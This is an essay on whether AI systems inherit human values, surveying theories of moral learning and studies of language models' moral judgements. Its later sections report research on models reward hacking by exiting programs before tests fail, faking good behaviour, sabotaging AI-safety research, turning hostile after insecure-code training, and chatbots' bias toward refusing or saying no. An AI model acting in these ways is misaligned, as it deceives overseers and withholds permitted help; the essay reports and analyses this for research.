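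However, the examples are not a random sample. Newspapers report robberies but rarely mention unanswered emails. A reader who thought the reported wrongs were typical would conclude that morality is mostly about dramatic actions. A model can partly correct for this if it also learns what makes a story newsworthy.

People use agreement as evidence too. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report experiments in which people used the level of agreement about a moral claim to judge whether it was true universally or only relative to some standard. Nichols, as May reports, compares this to an Australian child who thinks July is a winter month everywhere until she hears people in films call it a summer month. A language model's training data contains far more agreement and disagreement than any child has encountered. But people mostly write about the moral questions they disagree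 on, and rarely about claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as that murder is wrong. The model could therefore underestimate how much people agree.

Some moral learning depends on experiencing how other people's actions affect you. May suggests that people learn the exceptions to "don't lie" partly by finding out that some white lies don't hurt much. A model can only read about such experiences, but people have described them often enough that it may learn the same exceptions.

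The discussion so far has been about working out which rules a community has. A child who works out a rule usually also has some tendency to follow it. According to May, Nichols regards people as rule-following creatures and doubts that natural emotions can explain moral motivation. If he is right, a model that infers the same rules has learned a fact about people, and any tendency it has to follow the rules must have another source.

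### Innate drives

Byrnes thinks that human motives ultimately come from innate drives. His theory divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. At birth it produces little of use, but it gradually learns to model the world and make plans. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution fixed most of its wiring. It produces some reflexes directly and sends the learning subsystem signals, including rewards, that determine what that subsystem learns to do. According to an essay about Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social skills because their brains reward different things, even though the learning parts work in much the same way.

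The theory has to explain how people come to feel strongly about things that the steering subsystem cannot represent. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires will probably feel ashamed, yet no circuit in her brainstem represents the concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do.

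Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. A baby laughs at being tickled because an innate circuit responds to mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and strengthens its connections to the ones that help it predict the laughter. As the child learns more about the world, the assessor also strengthens its connections to neurons that represent awkward silences and teasing. Its predictions feed back to the steering subsystem, so an abstract joke can eventually set off the same innate response as tickling. A drive can thus become attached to concepts that no gene specifies.

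Some evidence supports parts of this picture. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect complicated innate machinery if Byrnes is right. Other researchers have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus involved in loneliness and in seeking company. In young songbirds, certain dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, so even a sophisticated comparison can drive a reward. But none of this directly confirms that Thought Assessors exist, and the Asterisk essay acknowledges that Byrnes has not fully worked out the details. Evidence about loneliness in mice also falls far short of explaining a person's sense of justice.

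In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including the desire for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward system. An AI system built like a brain would need some drives to become intelligent, probably including curiosity. He thinks it would not need social instincts, because these vary enormously among people who are all generally intelligent. Developers could instead reward it for something no animal has ever wanted for its own sake, such as a higher balance in a company's bank account. It might then understand human motives very well but share hardly any of them.

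Beren Millidge has argued that empathy arises by default in a mammal's brain, without special machinery for social motives. In his view, a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will tend to apply the same predictions to others, so seeing someone in pain feels bad. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* with the example of tofu and feta, which look alike, but a person who likes only one of them easily learns to feel differently about them. A brain could similarly learn that someone else's stubbed toe does not hurt. This seems a good reply to the claim that empathy is inevitable, though confusing other people's pain with one's own early in life might still have lasting effects.

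Byrnes's argument applies less directly to language models. He doubts that they will lead to general intelligence, and the Asterisk essay says that if they do, his model of the brain may not be very informative about AI safety. In his theory, all motives come from rewards, whereas a language model first learns to imitate people and can write as a kind person would without any reward for kindness. His worry becomes more relevant as developers rely more on rewards in post-training.

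### Why genes may be unable to specify values

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, starts from a related problem. Suppose an engineer wants a network to value trees. Before training, she cannot write a program to count the trees represented in the network's activity, because she does not know which units will represent trees. Turner argues that genes have the same limitation. People learn the concept of death, for example, and it probably does not form in a predictable place in the brain. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear, or one that detects thoughts about helping a relative or cheating on a partner.

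Genes can specify circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. One such circuit might produce a reward when a person sees a cute face. Turner concludes that the innate machinery behind human values is relatively simple and that the values come mostly from learning.

Turner argues that the concept of a person doesn't form in the same place in every brain. One objection is that the visual system learns edges first and then shapes, so the concept might always end up in roughly the same position relative to these. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit connected to the usual place would miss the concept, yet blind people care about others too.

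Turner is less sure of this than he used to be. In 2022 he first put the probability that genes have direct access to thoughts of this kind at less than 4%, then raised it to 8% and lowered it to 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% after researchers developed gradient routing, a technique that gives engineers some control over which part of a network learns what. If engineers can do this, evolution may have found a way to do it too.

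A nativist would probably reject an earlier step in Turner's argument, which is that the cortex likely starts out with random connections. Carruthers would point to what infants know about agents and objects. Turner says his argument could survive without this assumption, since values could be inaccessible to the genes even if the cortex has some structure at birth. That seems true for concepts like cheating on a partner, but it is more doubtful for agents and their goals, which infants seem to recognise so early that an innate circuit might well use them.

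Turner's argument and Byrnes's theory fit together fairly well. Thought Assessors would be one way for simple circuits to influence complicated values without locating any concept. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since Byrnes describes a larger set of drives that evolution tailored to each species. If a few simple rewards and the right experience are enough to produce human motives, developers might be able to reproduce those conditions for an AI system. But if human motives depend on hundreds of specialised signals, developers would first have to identify them, which neuroscientists are far from being able to do.

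### What text records of the drives

People constantly write about what their drives lead them to do, want and feel ashamed of, but they cannot describe the drives themselves because they cannot observe their own hypothalamus at work.

A network can still infer quite a lot. After reading thousands of descriptions of hunger, it can predict that a hungry person will become irritable and notice the smell of bread. It then has a model of hunger, much as a doctor who has never had a migraine has a model of migraines. The model helps it predict people, but does not necessarily lead it to make choices that promote eating. In the experiment with grids of red and white tiles, an agent trained on patterns that came from a human bias did not pick up the bias. Human descriptions of the patterns helped, so people's explanations of why they want things may help a network more than records of their choices.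 But the experiment tested a way of generalising, and a motive may be harder to pass on.

Text can also misrepresent what people want. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth distinguishes a person's values, the things that person yearns for when imagining them, from "Goodness", the messages people spread about what others should value. In many times and places, Goodness has included the message that men must not be attracted to other men. This usually did not change whom gay men were attracted to, but it made many of them ashamed or secretive. If a network were trained on what such a society published, its data would contain many condemnations and very few honest accounts.

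A commenter objected that this leaves out norms that people have made their own. A 12-year-old girl may love a style of clothing because older teenagers wear it, and she will be insulted if someone tells her she is only copying them. Wentworth agreed that the style is part of her values once it produces the feeling by itself. Text should be a better guide to these values, because the culture it records helped create them.

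The girl probably adopted the style because she has a drive to be like the people she admires. A language model also learns which clothes are fashionable, but it does so because this improves its predictions, and it has no desire to wear them.

One could reply that a system can have human motives without human drives. If its motivation is just what its choices promote, a model that did what a kind person would do in every situation would be kind, whatever the cause. This seems right, but the model may not match a kind person in situations that nobody has written about. Her sympathy still affects her there, whereas the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from its training data.

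Even an accurate copy of human motives might not be what people want from an AI system. Another commenter asked Wentworth about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals. On Wentworth's definition, torturing animals is among the sadist's values, and the rule against it belongs to Goodness. Developers would presumably want the AI system to follow the rule.

### Alignment by default

Post-training might turn a network's knowledge of human values into a motive. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth describes how this could happen without much deliberate effort. His argument has three steps:

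1. A system that predicts the world well must contain information about human values, because they affect what people do.
2. A neural network trained for prediction will represent human values in a simple form.
3. Later training on what people want will connect the system's choices to this representation.

The first step is easy to accept but establishes little. The imaginary program that simulates the whole physical world would contain human values, just as it would contain the temperature of a gas, but an engineer would not know how to identify them.

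For the second step, Wentworth relies on natural abstractions. Many neural networks represent trees with a single unit or a simple pattern of activity, which he takes as a sign that "tree" is a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is another, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

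The third step runs into what Wentworth calls the proxy problem. Developers cannot train a system directly on human values, only on a proxy such as ratings, which also depend on what the raters notice and what flatters them. With enough clean data, the hypothesis that fits best is "whatever gets high ratings", just as training can favour the human simulator in the diamond example. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for training to find this hypothesis. The system already has a simple representation of human values that predicts the ratings fairly well, so training might lead it to use that instead, in Wentworth's words, "as a proxy for our proxy".

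An example with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose training works like Bayesian inference, and a system has to find out which of three things its raters are rewarding:

- Human values, which the system can already represent simply.
- The rating process, including the raters' mistakes. It disagrees with human values in one case out of 100. Because it is more complicated, its prior is a million times lower.
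- Long answers. This hypothesis disagrees with human values in half of all cases and has the same prior as human values.

Every label follows the rating process, except that some of them are flipped at random. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed, on average, for human values to beat long answers by 1,000 to 1, and for the rating process to catch up with human values:

| Labels flipped | To beat long answers | Until the rating process catches up |
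|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 800 |
| 40% | 170 | 17,000 |

The system favours human values when the number of labels falls between these two limits. More noise raises both limits. Developers of large models can collect far more than 17,000 labels, so on these assumptions they would easily exceed the upper limit. If the raters made systematic mistakes in one case out of ten, the upper limit would be a tenth as high. Wentworth himself says that such a range may not exist.

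He gives the third step a 10–20% probability if the second holds, and the whole path about 10%. These estimates assume that developers will try various training objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. He considers deception the most likely failure. It need not be intentional, because selecting systems this way tends to favor those that are good at seeming to do what people want, whether or not they do it.

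His estimate for the long run is about half as high, because the first aligned system would have to help people align its successors, and nobody could be sure that it was aligned. If the approach did work, he thinks it would work very well, because the system would be pursuing an essentially correct model of human values and its successors would have fewer errors to make worse.

### Objections and Wentworth's later view

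Several objections concern what the system would identify as "human values". One reviewer of the essay pointed out that the phrase has at least two meanings. It could mean the values people would hold after an ideal process of reflection, but nobody could recognise ten examples of those. It could also mean whatever people refer to when they use the phrase. A language model can certainly learn that meaning, but it is full of contradictions and showing off. The reviewer did not want to live with an AI system that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the term.

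Another version of the objection is that there are many possible abstractions of human values, and training might pick the wrong one. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that the only ones that matter are those an AI system would use. However, it tentatively suggests that the most natural of these is something more basic that underlies the values people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue, rather than those values themselves.

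Wentworth has since said that almost everyone misunderstood his claim. He is confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, meaning that people care about things like trees and other people, not arbitrary collections of atoms. He later put the probability at 85% or more. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. This is a large concession, because two people can have the same concept of a forest and disagree about whether to cut it down.

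A second reviewer restated the argument in terms of how many labels a learner needs. If human values are simple to express using what the system has already learned, the system needs fewer labels to learn them. But it still needs some, and a wrong hypothesis could fit all of them and fail disastrously later. The reviewer thought Wentworth had looked harder for flaws in rival methods than in his own.

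In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth compared his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity. Wentworth guessed that their main disagreement was over natural abstractions, and gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI to have alien concepts.

Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find something like the concept of an electron in an AI system. He expects much larger differences in "reflective" concepts, which depend partly on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because it depends on effort, and an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He thinks human values are heavily reflective, which is plausible because much of what people care about is how they feel and whether they control their own lives.

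Others in the discussion answered that a system that has to predict people needs to model their feelings and goals, whether or not it has any of its own. This answer is strong for language models, because their training text is full of people complaining about effort and pain. But one person who gave this answer added that there was no particular reason to expect the system's own values to resemble the human values it models.

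Yudkowsky also doubted that current methods can reliably point an AI system at any goal its builders choose, even if the system has the right concept. Wentworth agreed and said that his hopes mostly do not depend on this kind of training. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes his alternative, in which researchers would learn to interpret a network's internal concepts, find one that is a good target, and "retarget the search" by redirecting the part of the system that looks for plans toward that concept. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) says that the plan has not changed much. The plan would avoid the problem with ratings, but it only works if the system has a search process that researchers can redirect, and someone still has to choose the concept.

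Others think 10% was too low. *Wentworth's scheme of alignment by default is not the only scheme* argues that systems trained mainly to predict human data could become very powerful and still be reasonably safe, even if nobody learns to aim them at arbitrary goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) accepts the thesis in the abstract but calls it misleading about the systems developers are actually building.

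Language models have made the second step of Wentworth's argument look better than it did in 2020, at least if "human values" means what people say about them. But they may have made the third step harder. A network trained on so much writing about people has also learned a great deal about how they make mistakes and what flatters them, so the rating process is no longer a complicated hypothesis for it. In the example above, if the prior on the rating process were 1,000 times lower instead of a million times lower, that hypothesis would catch up after half as many labels.

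## What language models show about inherited values

If Wentworth's argument is right, a network trained only to predict text will represent human values in some simple form. Researchers can look for these representations in pretrained language models, before post-training teaches the models which answers people like.

### Moral judgements without human labels

Pretrained models often do badly when someone simply asks them a moral question. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, investigated whether the models lack the knowledge or just fail to use it. They gave four open models unlabelled claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". An algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) then searched for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

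α Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The first term, weighted by α, is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second term penalises contradictions, such as rating A above B and B above A. The search, which uses no human judgements, starts with a few random labels, proposes labels for the other claims, and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score.

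The first test used 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers. ICM's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, the smaller of two Llama models did little better than guessing, and the larger one scored about 75%. Alizadeh and colleagues also trained each model further, once on ICM's labels and once on human ones. Three of the four models did slightly better with ICM's labels.

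The second test used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios based on different moral theories. Training on human labels generally gave the best results here, though training on ICM's labels matched it on most tasks. ICM helped much more with some tasks than with others:

| Task | Model | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action clearly wrong? | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
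| Which experience is more pleasant? | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores on the second task to the difficulty of weighing consequences. But one of their examples requires judging whether it is more pleasant to play hide and seek with a little brother who giggles or with one who gets tired enough to nap without whining. That judgment seems to depend less on moral reasoning than on fine differences in how people feel.

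The results are good evidence that moral approval is one of the main ways a pretrained model sorts descriptions of what people do. Many other labellings would also be coherent, since labels based on whether a claim mentions a relative, for instance, would predict one another well. Earlier methods that relied on logical consistency alone often picked up irrelevant features of this kind. ICM's labels came close to moral judgement, although words like "polite" and "wrong" in the claims probably helped.

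This favours the emergentist view of what a network needs, since nobody built a moral grammar into these models. It is weaker evidence about children, because the adults who wrote the training text already had whatever moral grammar nativists think people are born with. Some of the ETHICS scenarios also came from Reddit, so the models may have been trained on the original discussions. ICM tests what a model can identify as wrong, not what its choices promote.

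Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models affirm human rights equally for different groups. They combined rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay". The pretrained models wrongly rejected about 12% of them, chatbot versions about 10%, and ICM about 4%. All made far fewer errors when the statements said "should have the right" instead. Some of the apparent bias may therefore reflect the fact that many people lack these rights in practice.

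### Whose values the models learn

The people who labelled ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, so a high score means agreement with them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. Each model answered two surveys 20 times. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as loyalty and purity, and the other covers how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce and euthanasia. The researchers then measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each person's, with what amounts to a correlation.

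All 20 models answered the moral concerns survey more like Americans than like Chinese people, as did every model that answered enough questions on the survey about justifiable actions. On the second survey, the average match with Americans was 0.30 higher than with Chinese people, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking the questions in a group's own language improved the match with that group by about 0.04, and telling a model that it shared the group's nationality had a similar effect.

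The survey of moral concerns is harder to interpret because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese participants. A model could therefore look somewhat American just by giving average answers. But every model skewed substantially more toward the Americans than the Chinese average did, so averaging does not explain all of the skew.

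The models also have less accurate knowledge of other people's values. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, asked models to estimate the moral views of people in 48 countries and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models overestimated moral concern in countries such as Canada and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and prompting in local languages did not remove the pattern. These models failed the prediction test, which differs from the Chinese and American comparison, where models gave their own answers.

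A model's answers can vary between languages without following the differences between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found this when they compared one multilingual model's answers with two large international surveys. The answers were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

The skew suggests that the data largely determine which version of human morality a model learns, as an emergentist would expect. A nativist could reply that the surveys measure how much weight people give to different concerns, and that the underlying distinctions, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it, might still be innate and universal. It is also unclear how much of the skew comes from pretraining, because most of the models in these studies were finished chatbots, and the people who rate chatbots' answers are often Western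 too.

### A bias towards doing nothing

People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions. A network trained on human writing might pick up this omission bias, and chatbots do have it. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes experiments in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave the same dilemmas to four chatbots and 285 Americans. The chatbots were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

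The chatbots also tended to answer "no" however someone phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that this bias was between 9.8 and 33.7 percentage points for the chatbots and 4.6 for people. When self-interest conflicted with helping others, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The chatbots also chose to help about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

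When Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1, the one trained as a chatbot had both biases strongly, but the pretrained one and one trained further on data from psychology experiments did not. So instead of being human biases that the chatbots absorbed from text and exaggerated, the biases seem to come from training the model to behave as its developers and users thought a good chatbot should. This is a small example of Wentworth's proxy problem, in which training on people's approval produces something other than their values.

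The comparison covers only one family of models, and a pretrained model might show no bias because its answers are noisy. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) shows that models can change their moral judgements when the options are called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", so a single question is poor evidence of what a model values.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, avoid part of this problem by asking about each dilemma in two ways. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects. Someone who thinks the deer should die should answer "yes" to asking and "no" to objecting, and someone who thinks it should live should do the opposite.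 Answering "no" to both means preferring inaction whatever happens to the deer.

Eight models answered "no" to both versions in between 6% and 55% of 218 dilemmas. The rate was lower for the larger model in each of three families:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

The average rate across all eight models was about 30%, but Lee and colleagues had chosen dilemmas likely to produce the bias. The average was about 17% for a random sample of the dilemmas they started with. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6.3%, but it answered "yes" to both versions 22.7% of the time, which is just as inconsistent.

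Lee and colleagues did not test people, so their results cannot show whether the larger models are more like people. The results do show that the bias is not a fixed part of what networks learn from people. This evidence favours neither theory of human learning. It is mainly a warning that a human-looking bias in a finished model may have come from post-training.

### When training on bad code spreads

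Training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can show how its values are connected. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions about unrelated subjects, the trained model gave seriously harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave none. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several cases in which training on narrow bad conduct made a model behave badly much more widely.

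In a control experiment, the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, so the assistant was helping the user instead of secretly harming them. Training on these examples did not produce the hostile answers. The model must therefore represent something like the distinction between helping and betraying someone, not just between good and bad code.

The experiment can be seen as a new-case test of the model's inductive bias. Two hypotheses fit the insecure code equally well:

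- The assistant writes insecure code but is otherwise decent.
- The assistant is malicious.

The training examples do not favour either, so the hostile answers suggest that the model is biased towards the second.

Later work helps explain why. Researchers at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona" that became more active after the harmful training. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the damage. Such patterns would plausibly form in pretraining, because information about a speaker's character helps to predict what they will say next.

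Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a model can learn to limit its bad advice to medicine, but only with extra pressure during training. A model that became generally harmful fitted the examples with a smaller change to its weights, and this solution was more stable. Training favoured the simpler solution, so "malicious character" is evidently a simple concept for the model.

These results are fairly strong evidence that models have learned a broad distinction between good and bad conduct from human writing. They favour the emergentist account, since ordinary pretraining produced the distinction. But models may not draw it where people do. Someone who learns that a programmer has sabotaged a client's software would reasonably stop trusting him with money, but would hardly expect him to want humanity enslaved. The model's concept of a bad character is more like a film villain,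 perhaps because its training text contains so many of them.

### Predicting which values move together

If a model represented goodness as a single quantity, training it to follow any good value should make it follow all the others better. Liu and colleagues tested how values affect one another using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models separately on each of 49 of these values, using two training methods, and tested each trained model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

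Suppose a model acts on some other value in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training and a′ afterwards. The effect of the training on that value is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a)/a if it is smaller.

If training a model on honesty raised its score for fairness from 60% to 80%, for example, the effect would be 0.5, because the training closed half the gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 30% would give −0.5.

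Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. One method compared written descriptions of the values. Another recorded the model's internal activity during responses that supported a value, subtracted the activity during responses that opposed it, and compared the resulting patterns between values. The written descriptions barely predicted the actual effects, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on internal activity reached 0.45, out of a maximum possible score of about 0.89. Values that people describe in similar terms therefore don't necessarily change together in a model.

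The internal patterns also helped predict how firmly a model would keep to its values. Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into each model's conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models returned to their values more often when those values had similar internal patterns, with a correlation of 0.43.

A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it shows that values in these models are partly connected. But they don't all rise and fall together. Liu and colleagues grouped a larger list of values by their internal patterns and got four clusters, roughly about caring for the user, careful work, the welfare of society, and integrity. This grouping described the effects of training better than an existing one based on theories of human values. That is only weak evidence that the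 models organise values differently from people, because nobody has measured the corresponding effects in people.

The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84. If goodness were a natural abstraction, different learners should represent it similarly, as these models did. But they would probably be similar even if it were not, because they came from only two families, both trained on large amounts of human text.

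### What models read about AI

A model can correctly predict what a good person would do and still predict that an AI system would do something else. Its training text contains a lot about AI, from stories about murderous robots to research on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's behaviour by pretraining four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed most of the text about AI from one version's data. They added invented documents, making up about 1% of the data, to two others. In these documents, AI systems in difficult situations behaved either well or badly.

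They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. For example, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered similar situations to about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action:

| Pretraining text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
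|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first model's 45% may reflect near-random choice more than bad values. The fall to 6% on questions the documents did not cover is more impressive, because the model could not have learned the answers to those questions.

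All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with good examples. Even the model pretrained with bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that including clear examples of bad conduct in pretraining may make such conduct easier to remove in post-training.

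Developers may not have to repeat all of pretraining to get most of the benefit. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the finished model chose the bad action about 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they added them throughout.

These results count against a simple version of the idea that networks inherit human goodness. If learning what people consider good were enough to make a model act on it, a few billion words about AI should not have mattered so much. The results fit emergentism's emphasis on data very well, but they also show that a model learns different things from text about how people behave and text about how AI behaves. The models were small, the tests were multiple-choice questions, and the post-training did not reward models for solving problems, as large developers now do. Good examples also did not prevent emergent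 misalignment, so later training could still misalign models that had a better starting point.

### Whether goodness survives optimisation

Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, has learned a general concept of goodness. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that the consequences depend on whether this concept is natural, in which case almost any capable learner would form it, or only convergent.

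If goodness is natural, training a capable enough learner on human data might produce something close to it. Handing important decisions to AI systems would then be safer, and refusing to do so could even be risky, because people might retrain a good system to serve narrower goals. If the concept is only convergent, Opus 3 might be genuinely good in ordinary situations and still have a concept of goodness that differs from people's in ways nobody has noticed, much as image classifiers do well on ordinary pictures but fail on adversarial ones.

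The essay's main concern is that strong optimisation would find such differences. Suppose an AI system considers many plans and carries out the one that its concept of goodness rates highest. One plan in 1,000 is harmful, but the concept mistakenly rates such plans above all the others. The concept would do very well in testing because it is right about the other 999, but the more plans the system considers, the more likely it is to carry out a harmful one. The chance is 1% with ten plans, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.99% with 10,000.

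This assumes that harmful plans get the highest ratings. If they were no more likely than other plans to be rated highly, the chance of choosing a harmful one would stay at one in 1,000 however many plans the system considered. Someone who thinks goodness is natural could therefore accept that the system's concept contains errors and still expect them to be mostly harmless. The adversarial images cast doubt on this expectation, because the errors that optimisation finds there are plentiful and severe.

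Commenters on the essay disagreed about how natural a concept goodness is. One guessed that agents very different from humans would not converge on the human concept, but might need it to predict people. Another pointed out that moral instincts probably evolved because people are social primates who cooperate with many non-relatives. Human cultures would then share a concept of goodness that intelligent insects living in colonies might lack. This nativist explanation of why people agree suggests that a network would have to learn the concept from human data.

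Reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, is one form of strong optimisation. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing the tests on tasks where it could cheat. It learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. It also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage research on AI safety, although nobody had rewarded it for any of this. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on tasks that involved software tools.

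That last result resembles the failure the essay warns about, because the model behaved well in the cases its trainers had covered and badly in others. But a second result suggests a different explanation. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the bad behavior no longer spread to other cases. The effect of learning to cheat therefore depended on whether cheating broke the rules. The model apparently kept a fairly human concept of cheating throughout, and training changed what it was inclined to do.

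Training with a good aim can also have unintended bad effects. In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues reported that training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them agree with users too readily and make substantially more errors. According to Liu and colleagues, such models can also become more likely to promote conspiracy theories. People sometimes make the same mistake when they comfort a friend with something untrue. The models may have learned to connect warmth with flattery from human text, in which case they inherited a human failing along with the value of warmth.

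These experiments don't settle whether goodness is natural or only convergent, and they provide little evidence about whether human morality is innate. They show that further training easily changes a model's behavior, but its concept of goodness could stay the same when that happens. To test the essay's claim, researchers would have to examine the concept itself. They could have a model search for the plans it rates as best, both before and after extensive reinforcement learning, and ask well-informed people to evaluate those plans. Plans unlike anything in the training text would be the most useful.
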